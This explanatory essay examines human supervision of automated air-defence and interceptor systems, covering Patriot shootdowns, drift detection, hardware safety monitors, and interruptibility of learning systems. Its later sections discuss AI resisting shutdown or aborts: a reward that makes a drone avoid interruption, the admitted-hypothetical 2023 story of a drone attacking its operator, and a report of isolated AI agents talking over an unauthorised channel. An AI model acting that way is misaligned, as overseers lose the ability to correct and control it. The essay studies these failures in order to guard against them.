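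Hawley traces the problem to designers who automated whatever they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, without asking whether people could do it. Over about 25 years, Patriot crews gradually went from operating the system to supervising its automation, while their training and procedures changed little.

This change turned much of the crew's work from deciding whether to approve each shot into monitoring, where a person who wants to stop a shot has to disagree with the computer and act unprompted before the missile launches. Requiring approval does not guarantee a real decision either. Hawley counts human control as effective only when soldiers are the ultimate decision-makers, so an operator who approves everything does not have effective control.

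The accidents alone don't show how much automation bias contributed, because the crews were also short of time and information. A Patriot crew without the computer's label might have fired anyway. An experiment could separate these causes by giving two groups of trained crews the same tracks and showing the computer's labels, some of them wrong, to only one group. If the group with labels fired at mislabelled friendly aircraft more often, the labels would be responsible for the difference.

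### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E jets crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack on the country. U.S. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake (Antena 3, *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, 2026). All six crew members ejected. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation (444, *A kuvaiti légvédelem tévedésből lelőtt három amerikai gépet*, 2026).

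According to Antena 3, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 who fired three missiles at what he took for enemy aircraft, although the phrase "air defences" suggests a missile battery. The Command declined to comment further. If the sources are right, a human pilot misidentified the aircraft, and the incident was not a failure to supervise an automated battery.

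### How many units one person can watch

The crews in these cases were dealing with a handful of tracks. In a larger network, a supervisor may fail simply by being busy elsewhere. Call the time that a unit can safely go without attention its neglect time, and the time the supervisor needs to check it the interaction time. While one unit looks after itself, the supervisor can check others, so:

units per supervisor = neglect time / interaction time + 1

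If a circling drone can go 60 seconds between checks and each check takes 15 seconds, the supervisor can check four other drones before returning to the first, so one supervisor can handle at most five drones.

At that limit the supervisor never has a free moment, and the formula assumes that the drones need attention in perfect rotation. If both times instead follow exponential distributions with the same averages, a drone in a group of five waits an average of 19 seconds for the supervisor, compared with 7 seconds in a group of three. A commander who expects surprises should therefore keep the group well below the formula's maximum size.

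The limit is lower for missiles, because one may finish its flight while the supervisor is checking another. Suppose 50 interceptors launch together on 40-second flights, each check takes 15 seconds, and sending and carrying out an abort takes 2. One supervisor could check only two of the 50 in time to abort them. Twenty-five supervisors could check them all if they divided the tracks perfectly, but they would need someone to coordinate them, and each would see only a small part of the battle.

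### Stopping many engagements at once

A large network therefore needs group orders, which stop every engagement of a certain kind, or rules that prevent such engagements. Suppose a faulty identification rule has sent 5 of the 50 interceptors after friendly jets and 3 after real attackers. The supervisor could check the interceptors one at a time, abort all 50, or abort only the 8 that relied on the rule.

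| Order | Wrong engagements stopped (of 5) | Right engagements lost (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Check two interceptors at random | 0.2 on average | 0 |
| Abort all 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Abort the 8 that relied on the rule | 5 | 3 |

Checking engagements individually weakens the defence least, but it would stop very few of the mistaken interceptions. Aborting everything is worthwhile only if a wrong interception does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. For the narrower order, that ratio needs to be only 0.6, but the supervisor must first work out which rule was at fault. Forty seconds may be too short for that, although identifying the rule would still prevent later launches.

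A group order also makes a supervisor's mistakes more harmful. A supervisor who wrongly suspects a rule that produced 30 correct engagements could abort them all with one message and let 30 attackers through. An intruder who forged the message could do the same. A network could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to confirm any order that aborts more than a set number of engagements, though this would delay the order by a few seconds.

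Rules set in advance don't depend on anyone noticing anything during the battle. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board suggested designating safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor protects a jet with broken IFF even if the supervisor is looking elsewhere, but it also protects an enemy who discovers its location. Such rules can restrict the defenders' own operations. After the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Shukla, the group sharply reduced its flying and adopted more restrictive air-defence procedures.

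### Is better training enough?

Many people who have studied these accidents want to keep the automation and improve the crews and their displays. Their best argument is speed. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require an automatic system like Patriot's, and Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that the response to the shootdowns might slow future operations. But Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say in firing without much delay.

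The Gettysburg incident supports the case for training in one respect. The ship's captain decided to fire, so requiring human consent would have changed nothing, but a crew that had practised with the carrier and with faulty IFF would have been more likely to ask whether the last jets had landed. TWZ reports that the Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system. A Navy officer said the IFF problem had also affected ships other than the cruisers.

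But training cannot supply missing information. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, and the battery that shot them down could not have learned this through better training. The Board found that communications and data-sharing were so poor that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Training is also easy to cut when a navy is busy, as the shortened group exercise shows. And a crew trained to question the computer still needs time to do so, which a more automatic system may not allow.

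The Research Laboratory recommended re-examining the automation and the operators' roles as well as developing better crews. The Board wanted Patriot to move towards human control of engagements, with exercises that included "unbriefed surprises". Together, these recommendations seem right for Iraq in 2003, where nine ballistic missiles in a month did not justify running 40 American batteries largely automatically under thousands of friendly flights. If a hundred missiles arrived together, the same approach could cause more deaths than it prevented.

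The amount of automation should therefore depend on the threat and on the state of the equipment. Shukla similarly argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, but that superiors should take tighter control when IFF and data links are failing. On the night of the shootdown, tighter control could have meant requiring Gettysburg to ask the carrier before firing at any unidentified track near the landing pattern. The staff aboard Truman had little reason to impose such a rule, because nobody had told them about that evening's IFF failures.

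## How do small unauthorised changes by a unit go unnoticed, and what catches them?

The staff aboard Truman heard a voice on the radio telling them to stop shooting, but other failures give no such warning. An interceptor may slip a few metres sideways every second, or its software may widen a search area by one per cent at a time, and each change looks like ordinary variation. Even an alert supervisor with a perfect link may fail to stop this drift, because nobody orders an abort without some sign that one is needed.

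### Adjustments, errors and unauthorised changes

Suppose a drone has permission to pursue one target inside a box five kilometres wide. It turns slightly into the wind to hold its course, and later swings two kilometres north because the target does. Both adjustments are legitimate because the controller delegated them, and operators would soon ignore an alarm that sounded at every such change.

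In a technical error, something breaks or a calculation goes wrong. If a drone's compass reads two degrees off, the drone flies two degrees off while its software calculates that it is on course. An unauthorised change can occur even when the equipment is working perfectly. The software selects an action that the permission does not cover, such as following a target out of its permitted area to improve the chance of a hit. The cause may be a badly written instruction, an intruder's alteration or, in a system that learns, training that rewarded it for avoiding interruption.

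A drone with a faulty compass and a drone whose software is choosing actions outside its limits can look the same on a radar screen. If either is 300 metres outside its permitted area, a controller with only seconds to act can recall it without knowing why it went there. The cause matters more afterwards. Technicians can replace a compass and return one drone to service, but if the software is at fault, they may have to ground every drone that runs it.

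None of this works unless someone has written the limits down as numbers. If the permission's only limit is "stay near the airfield", nobody can tell whether the drone has exceeded it.

### Why a controller misses drift

Many alarms check each change separately. Suppose an alarm sounds when an interceptor's heading changes by more than two degrees between reports. Ten changes of one degree in the same direction would turn the interceptor ten degrees without setting off the alarm, and after another ten kilometres it would be about 1.7 kilometres off course.

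The controller may also receive too few reports. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and reports every ten seconds covers 500 metres between reports, which is enough to leave a permitted area and come back. Jamming lengthens the gaps. A large network may also be set to report less often so that dozens of interceptors can share a radio channel, which makes a long silence look normal.

Most reports about a unit come from the unit itself. If a drone with a bad compass calculates its position from its heading and speed, the position it sends contains the same error, so the controller's display shows the drone exactly where it should be.

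The plan used for comparison can also change during the flight, because the network has to recalculate the interceptor's path as the target moves. If each new path starts from the interceptor's current position, the update erases the deviation so far. An interceptor that drifts 10 metres sideways every second ends a 40-second flight 400 metres from its original path, but a display that compares it with a plan one second old never shows more than 10 metres.

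Comparing units helps if only one is drifting. If 49 drones place the airfield at the same point and the fiftieth places it 100 metres further east, the fiftieth probably has a fault. But a false satellite-navigation signal that shifts all 50 by 100 metres leaves the distances between them unchanged, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A majority vote can even make matters worse. If 40 drones accept the false signal and 10 have a different receiver that rejects it, the vote will overrule the 10 that are right.

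Agreement among units is also weaker evidence if they can influence one another, and designers can't assume that units are isolated. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it because a timing error had grown by a few thousandths of a second per hour until the system looked for the missile in the wrong place. Neither the crew nor the computer decided to hold fire, but the gradual growth of the error makes this a clear example of drift in air defence.

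The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, traced the fault in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only in that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds.

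That means multiplying by 0.1, which has endless digits in binary, as a third does in decimal. The computer could hold only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest, making the number about one part in a million too small. The resulting error grew in proportion to how long the system had been running.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
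| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The 687-metre shift implies a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour given elsewhere in GAO's report, the shift would be about 575 metres, still about four times what the system could tolerate.

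A slow clock should not have mattered much, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the clock is slow by the same fraction at both pulses, nearly all of the error cancels. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why the error did not cancel. When programmers adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time but did not insert it everywhere the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way, so the accumulated error, which had been harmless when it cancelled, stayed in the result in full and became dangerous.

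The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The shift grows steadily, so 20% in eight hours means 50% in 20. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that crews would not run one for so long.

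The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Doing so every eight hours would have taken each battery offline for at most four and a half minutes a day, and the six batteries around Dhahran could presumably have taken turns. The crews could do this without understanding binary arithmetic, but somebody had to tell them how often to restart. Comparing batteries would not have helped much, because two Patriots with the same software, switched on at the same time, would have had the same error.

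### Repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, automatic commands accumulated even though each one stayed within its limit, much as the clock error had accumulated at Dhahran. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

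MCAS could at first move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016 and allowed the system to activate at lower speeds, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall.

The limit on MCAS applied to each activation, not to the total movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the logic. Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. In an example with invented numbers, MCAS moves the stabiliser by the limit of 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse only 2. After ten rounds the stabiliser is 5 degrees out of position, twice the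 limit, although no single command has exceeded it.

In October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high, and the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command but did not fully reverse the last few, and all 189 people aboard died. A false sensor reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 with 157 aboard. It is a weaker example of slow accumulation because the NTSB describes only three activations.

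In both cases, MCAS acted as designed on a false reading. The safety assessment mistakenly treated a limit on each command as if it limited the total. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would promptly restore the stabiliser.

An international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) found that Boeing considered several mistaken activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each. Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated activation with test pilots in June 2016 and reached the same conclusion, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*.

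That month an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it probably was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The House Committee notes that this happened on both aircraft.

Boeing's simulator tests did not expose the problem. They reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the failed sensor, so the pilots didn't face the other alarms that distracted the accident crews. Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested the higher limit, the full 2.5 degrees, in a simulator. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found it had not, while the NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the March 2016 change. Neither account describes a test of repeated activations.

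Key certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft, also did not know that the limit had been increased, although the agency's flight-test staff did. Boeing did not send the FAA documents about the increase, according to a government inspector's findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Something similar could happen in an interceptor network if a software update widened the units' delegated limits and only the technicians who installed it knew.

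Boeing had used a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. The House Committee reports that this version could move the stabiliser only once per activation. It took readings from at least two sensors, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### Adding up small deviations

A controller can look for drift by adding up small deviations instead of judging each one separately. Suppose an interceptor is flying at 1,000 metres per second towards the point where its own seeker takes over, and its heading is half a degree to the right of the planned one. A radar measures the heading five times a second, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation (σ) of one degree. The steady half-degree bias is therefore 0.5σ, too small to stand out in a single reading.

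The simplest detector sounds an alarm when one reading is more than 3σ to the right of the plan. With no bias, this happens by chance about once in 741 readings. With a bias of 0.5σ, it happens about once in 161, because the random error still has to exceed 2.5σ.

A cumulative sum keeps a running total. After each reading, the computer adds the deviation from the plan, subtracts a small allowance, here 0.25σ, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative. If x is the latest deviation, then

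new total = max(0, old total + x − 0.25σ)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 8σ. If the interceptor is on course, the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero, and a false alarm occurs about once in 740 readings, nearly the same rate as before. With a bias of 0.5σ, the total tends to grow by 0.25σ per reading and reaches 8σ after about 29 readings on average.

| Steady bias | Average readings until the 3σ alarm | Average readings until the cumulative-sum alarm |
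|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | about 740 |
| 0.25σ | 336 | 84 |
| 0.5σ | 161 | 29 |
| 1σ | 44 | 11 |
| 3σ | 2 | 3 |

In this example, 29 readings take about six seconds, by which time the interceptor is 50 metres off course. The 3σ alarm takes 32 seconds on average, by which time the interceptor is 280 metres off course. In the earlier 40-second flight, evidence of a mistake was useful only if it appeared within 18 seconds of launch, so the 3σ alarm would usually come too late.

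Both alarms give false alarms too often to trigger an automatic abort. A 40-second flight produces 200 readings, and either alarm would go off by chance in more than one correct flight in five. Raising the cumulative sum's alarm level to 16σ cuts false alarms to about one in 43,000 readings, while the average time to detect the bias only doubles, to 61 readings, or 12 seconds. A single-reading alarm with equally few false alarms would need about 5,600 readings, or nearly 19 minutes, to detect the same bias.

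The 3σ alarm catches a sudden large change slightly sooner than the running total does, so a controller should run both detectors. It should also keep a second running total for drift to the left. A bias smaller than the allowance can persist for a long time before the running total raises an alarm. A separate limit on the total distance from the planned path would catch it, since a small bias does harm only by adding up.

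These figures assume that the radar's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the antenna is mounted half a degree out of line, the cumulative sum will detect that just as reliably, and the error will look like the interceptor's. The crew can check for this by measuring an object whose position they already know.

The same method could have worked at Dhahran. The range gate was shifting steadily in one direction, so a running total of each Scud's distance from the gate's centre would have grown with every missile tracked. But the American batteries did not record those distances.

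### An outside view and a fixed plan

To detect drift, a controller needs a measurement that does not come from the unit. A ground radar that tracks the interceptor will reveal the error caused by a faulty compass, or by a false satellite signal that has moved all 50 drones together. But the radar is not independent if it is mounted on a moving truck that finds its position from the same satellites, because the false signal may then shift the radar's measurements too.

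Independently tracking friendly interceptors takes radar time away from searching for attackers, and in a large raid the defenders may have none to spare. Tracking also shows only where a unit is, not whether it has changed its settings. A drone may be exactly on course but have a longer list of permitted targets than its controller approved.

A network could also protect the plan that the controller approved by keeping an unaltered copy alongside the working plan that it updates during the flight. It could then check how much of the difference between the two is due to the target's movement. This would be better than an alarm at every difference, which would be useless because an interceptor has to follow a manoeuvring target. If the target has moved 900 metres north of its predicted path and the interceptor's aim point has moved 1,300 metres north, the other 400 metres need another explanation.

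Only the controller should be able to replace the approved plan, since doing so amounts to giving a new authorisation. This protection is easily lost if a busy supervisor accepts every update without looking, much as Patriot crews accepted the computer's labels. The plan used as the reference then goes back to changing whenever the unit does.

### Limits enforced by separate hardware

Detecting an unauthorised change takes time, and a supervisor then has to respond. A hard limit blocks a forbidden action whether or not anyone has noticed the change or responded to it. But if the same computer chooses the action and enforces the limit, one fault can affect both.

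*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety monitor for search-and-rescue drones. The software that coordinates the swarm is complex and hard to predict, so the design does not rely on it for safe flight. The monitor is simpler and runs on its own hardware. It checks each drone against fixed rules and can override the swarm software. For example, if a motor's measured speed differs too much from its commanded speed, the monitor limits how fast the drone may fly. If satellite positioning becomes too poor, it makes the drone land.

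The monitor sends its commands over a dedicated channel, so a flood of messages on the drone's main data network cannot block them. In the paper's example, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and restricts the drone within another 50. The drone then becomes a radio relay, and neighbouring drones take over its part of the search.

The paper also calculates that the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the flight computer's dangerous faults to keep uncontrolled crashes below one per 10 million hours. This assumes that the flight computer develops a dangerous fault once per 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself accounts for one uncontrolled crash per 100 million hours.

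That figure is a requirement rather than a result, and Giacomossi and colleagues have not built or flown the hardware. They acknowledge that a shared power supply or clock could disable the monitor along with the computer it watches. Their sample values for a severe motor fault give about 93 milliseconds before the drone tilts too far to recover, but they allow 100 milliseconds for detecting the fault and responding.

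The monitor is better at catching sudden faults than drift. Its rules compare current readings with fixed thresholds, so a small error that stays below the threshold would not trigger them, however long it lasts. Some of the drone's modules also report on their own condition, so a module with an undetected fault may report that it is healthy. Designers could add a cumulative sum of deviations and a few independent sensors, but each addition would make the monitor harder to check thoroughly, and it is trustworthy largely because it is simple enough to check that way.

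An interceptor would need different rules, because the proposed monitor sends a drone home when it loses contact with the swarm, and an enemy could exploit that by jamming. A monitor on an interceptor could instead store the permitted area and the time the permission expires, and control the circuit that arms the warhead. The guidance software could then calculate any course, but it could not arm the warhead outside that area or after that time.

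Such limits cap the harm that drift can do, but they allow any drift that stays within them. A drone confined to a box five kilometres wide can still be several kilometres from where it should be. A narrower box would catch more drift but also stop more drones that were legitimately following a target. As MCAS showed, the monitor also has to limit the total change, not just each command.

### Logs and software checks

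Some changes never appear in a unit's movements. To find them, investigators need a record of the unit's actions and settings, and they need to know that nobody has edited that record.

In a tamper-evident log, the computer adds to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes its code and every code after it, so the altered log no longer matches a copy of the latest code stored elsewhere. The outside copy is essential because an intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes. The method does not check whether entries were accurate when they were written, so the drone with the bad compass would still produce an intact log of wrong positions.

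The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion piece about automated military systems, argues that logs usually record what happened but seldom the factors behind the system's decision. It recommends recording the system's observations and its confidence in them, the options it considered and their scores, and the version of the model that was running. Those records would help to distinguish a technical error from an unauthorised change. Investigators should check the sensors if the log shows that a drone's software had calculated a position inside the box, but check the software if it had correctly placed the drone outside and scored that option highest.

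Keeping a log does not mean anybody will act on it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that traceability requirements may "merely demonstrate control on paper". The Israeli recorders revealed the Patriot's drift before the Scud arrived, but the Army did not turn that evidence into a usable instruction in time.

A controller can use software attestation to check a unit before launch. The controller sends the unit a random number, which the reply must include so that nobody can replay an old one. A protected chip in the unit calculates a code from the installed software and settings, signs the code and the number with a secret key, and sends them back. If the code differs from the one for the approved version, the controller can withhold permission to launch. This would catch a widened target list, which radar could not detect, provided that the check covers settings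 as well as programs.

Checking a unit's code against an approved version is less useful for software that keeps learning after installation, because the code would stop matching after the first legitimate change. Designers could freeze such software before each mission, or keep its delegated limits in a separate file that it cannot alter and check only that file.

Attestation also shows only which software a unit is running, not whether that software works properly. The Patriot at Dhahran would have passed a check against the version the Army had installed. But after 16 February, the Army could have checked against the corrected version, listed the batteries that still lacked it and told their crews to restart the systems every few hours until it arrived.

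## Will a learning system accept being reversed?

A software check can confirm that an interceptor is running the approved version, but it cannot show what that version learned to do in training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. If the reward counts successful interceptions, an abort lowers the score, so training may favour behaviour that makes aborts rarer.

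### How an abort comes to count as a loss

A conventional guidance program has no score to protect. Under proportional navigation, a standard method, a missile turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

N is a constant that engineers choose in advance. An abort ends the calculation. A bug or a broken receiver may prevent an abort order from working, but past aborts don't change the formula, so they don't make later orders less likely to work.

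Image-recognition software that only labels objects is nearly as safe in this respect. It learns from examples, but it is rewarded for correct labels and chooses no actions. The problem arises when designers train a system to choose targets and courses to earn a later reward. It is unclear whether any interceptor in service works this way.

Suppose engineers train a drone in a simulator, where simulated supervisors abort one engagement in ten. The drone earns 1 point for each interception and 0 for anything else, including an abort, so training favours any behaviour that makes aborts less frequent. Some of that behaviour may be welcome, such as choosing plainly hostile targets. But an interception earns the same point whether a supervisor saw no reason to abort or saw one and failed to act on it.

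Changing the score can give the drone a reason to seek aborts. If an abort also earns 1 point, the drone can collect points by starting chases that supervisors are sure to abort. Engineers could instead give it the points it would have expected from continuing, which is 0.8 if its estimated chance of success is 80%. The drone then neither gains nor loses by an abort, as long as the estimate is right. If its real chance against a fast target is only 50%, it scores more on average when aborted than when it continues. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe this kind of compensation as a first attempt at the problem. They look for a learner that neither prevents nor seeks interruptions.

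### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test to a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. A drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final permission. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said the drone's training had made it prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator when refused permission.

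No such test took place. On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He also said the Air Force had never run the experiment, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The story is therefore only a thought experiment, not evidence of what a drone would do. It illustrates a badly chosen reward, which the drone earns for destroying sites but not for obeying a refusal. It also assumes that the drone could harm its operator in the simulation, that it tried this often enough to learn from it, and that the designers had attached no penalty. A real training programme might avoid all three conditions, but only if its designers anticipated them.

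### The off-switch game

A system might have a reason to accept an override if it is unsure whether its plan is good and the supervisor knows more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

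Suppose an engagement has a 0.7 probability of being right, and is worth +10 if right and −20 if wrong. If the system acts alone, it averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it defers to a perfect supervisor, who allows the right engagements and stops the wrong ones, it averages 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it switches itself off, it gets 0.

A real supervisor makes mistakes. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the engagement is right or wrong, deferring yields

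0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring is better than acting alone as long as the supervisor's error rate, e, is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Wrong engagements do so much harm here that even a supervisor only slightly better than a coin toss is worth obeying.

A robot gains from leaving itself open to shutdown only if the supervisor's choice carries information about whether its plan was good. Being switched off by lightning provides no such information, so a robot that expects random shutdowns has nothing to gain by allowing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows roughly what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

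The result also depends heavily on the probability that the system assigns to the engagement being right. The table varies only that probability and keeps the values at +10 and −20.

| Estimated probability that the engagement is right | Expected value of acting alone | Supervisor error rate below which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

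An overconfident system is therefore dangerous even if its goals are right. Suppose the true probability that firing is correct is 0.7, but the software calculates 0.99, and the supervisor errs 10% of the time. The software would then act alone, for a true expected payoff of 1, when deferring would have yielded 5.7. The Patriot that mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile was not a learning system, but software with this goal that made a similarly confident mistake would have rejected the correction it needed.

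Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating a system's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An interceptor that treated every ballistic missile as a possible airliner would reliably defer, but it would be poor at defending against missiles.

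### When there is little time to defer

The original game puts no price on waiting. In air defence, a target keeps moving while the supervisor thinks, so some right engagements fail because the shot came too late. A hurried supervisor also makes more mistakes. If d is the share of right engagements lost to the delay, deferring yields

7(1 − e)(1 − d) − 6e

The next table uses invented values of e and d for three engagements.

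| Time for the supervisor to look | Supervisor error rate (e) | Right engagements lost by waiting (d) | Expected value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5% | 5% | 6.0 |
| 10 seconds | 20% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 5 seconds | 35% | 60% | −0.3 |

Acting alone still yields 1, so waiting for consent is clearly better with 20 seconds and worse with 5. With 5 seconds, the delay makes deferring a bad choice even though the supervisor's error rate is below the 46% limit.

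But the system doesn't have to choose between waiting and ignoring the supervisor. It can fire at once and accept an abort during the flight. Let p be the probability that an abort order arrives in time, which depends on the link and on the time budget for an abort. The expected value is then

1 + p(6 − 13e)

This is greater than 1 whenever e is below 0.46, no matter how poor the link is. With the hurried supervisor from the last row and a link that works half the time, it is about 1.7. A bad link makes obedience less useful, but a system with the right goal still has no reason to disobey the orders that arrive.

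The formula leaves out the loss of a wasted interceptor and the damage from falling debris. Its result also depends on how much harm a wrong engagement does. If that harm is 50 instead of 20, all three options in the five-second case (acting alone, waiting for consent, and firing with an abort available) are worth less than zero, and the system should hold fire.

Other assumptions are harder to repair. The 2016 paper models the supervisor's mistakes with a particular curve and the robot's beliefs with a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A designer could in principle estimate these for a particular supervisor and weapon, but the supervisor's error rate would be difficult to measure because wrong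 engagements are rare.

In the basic game, the human's choice is also the robot's only new information about whether the action is good. But an interceptor has a seeker and perhaps a camera, which may show things the supervisor can't see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players with incomplete views. In this example, a supervisor without the camera picture would have a higher e, so sending the picture back would strengthen the case for deferring if it didn't take too long.

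The largest assumption is that the system aims to benefit the human. A drone trained to earn points for interceptions has a different goal. If hitting an airliner earns the same points as any other interception, being unsure whether the target is an airliner gives the drone no reason to defer.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong ask whether a system that people repeatedly interrupt during training will learn the same behaviour as one that nobody interrupts. If it does in the long run, they call it safely interruptible.

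In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns 0. Ignoring the time each job takes, these shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

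The proposed remedy first treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings, so the robot acts for a while as if it had chosen to shut down. Whether this distorts its learning then depends on how it updates its estimates.

Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of going outside by adding the reward so far to the value of the best action available next. That action is carrying a box, worth 1, even on days when the operator forces a shutdown, so the estimate stays at 1. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that action is the forced shutdown, so the estimate falls to 0.5 and the robot stays indoors.

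Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the program updates its estimate using an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and unlimited chances to try every action in each one. Training an interceptor in a simulator could approximate these conditions, but a missile that has hit its target can't return to an earlier situation and try another action.

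The learner also has to keep exploring, so interruptions can't take effect every time. One schedule that meets the proofs' conditions lets a stop command fail with probability c/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the command still fails about 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration. No force would accept such failures in a missile over a city, although they do no harm in a simulator.

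Orseau and Armstrong note that engineers can avoid this by finishing the training before they apply interruptions. Freezing the software before each mission would therefore prevent the system from learning anything from a real abort, though it would keep any bad habit it had already learned in the simulator.

Safe interruptibility has a further drawback for interceptors. The system learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare for an abort. A planner that took aborts into account might keep an interceptor away from towns so that the wreckage would fall somewhere harmless. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar difficulty. They want a machine that knows about an interruption in advance to limit the disruption to its work, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

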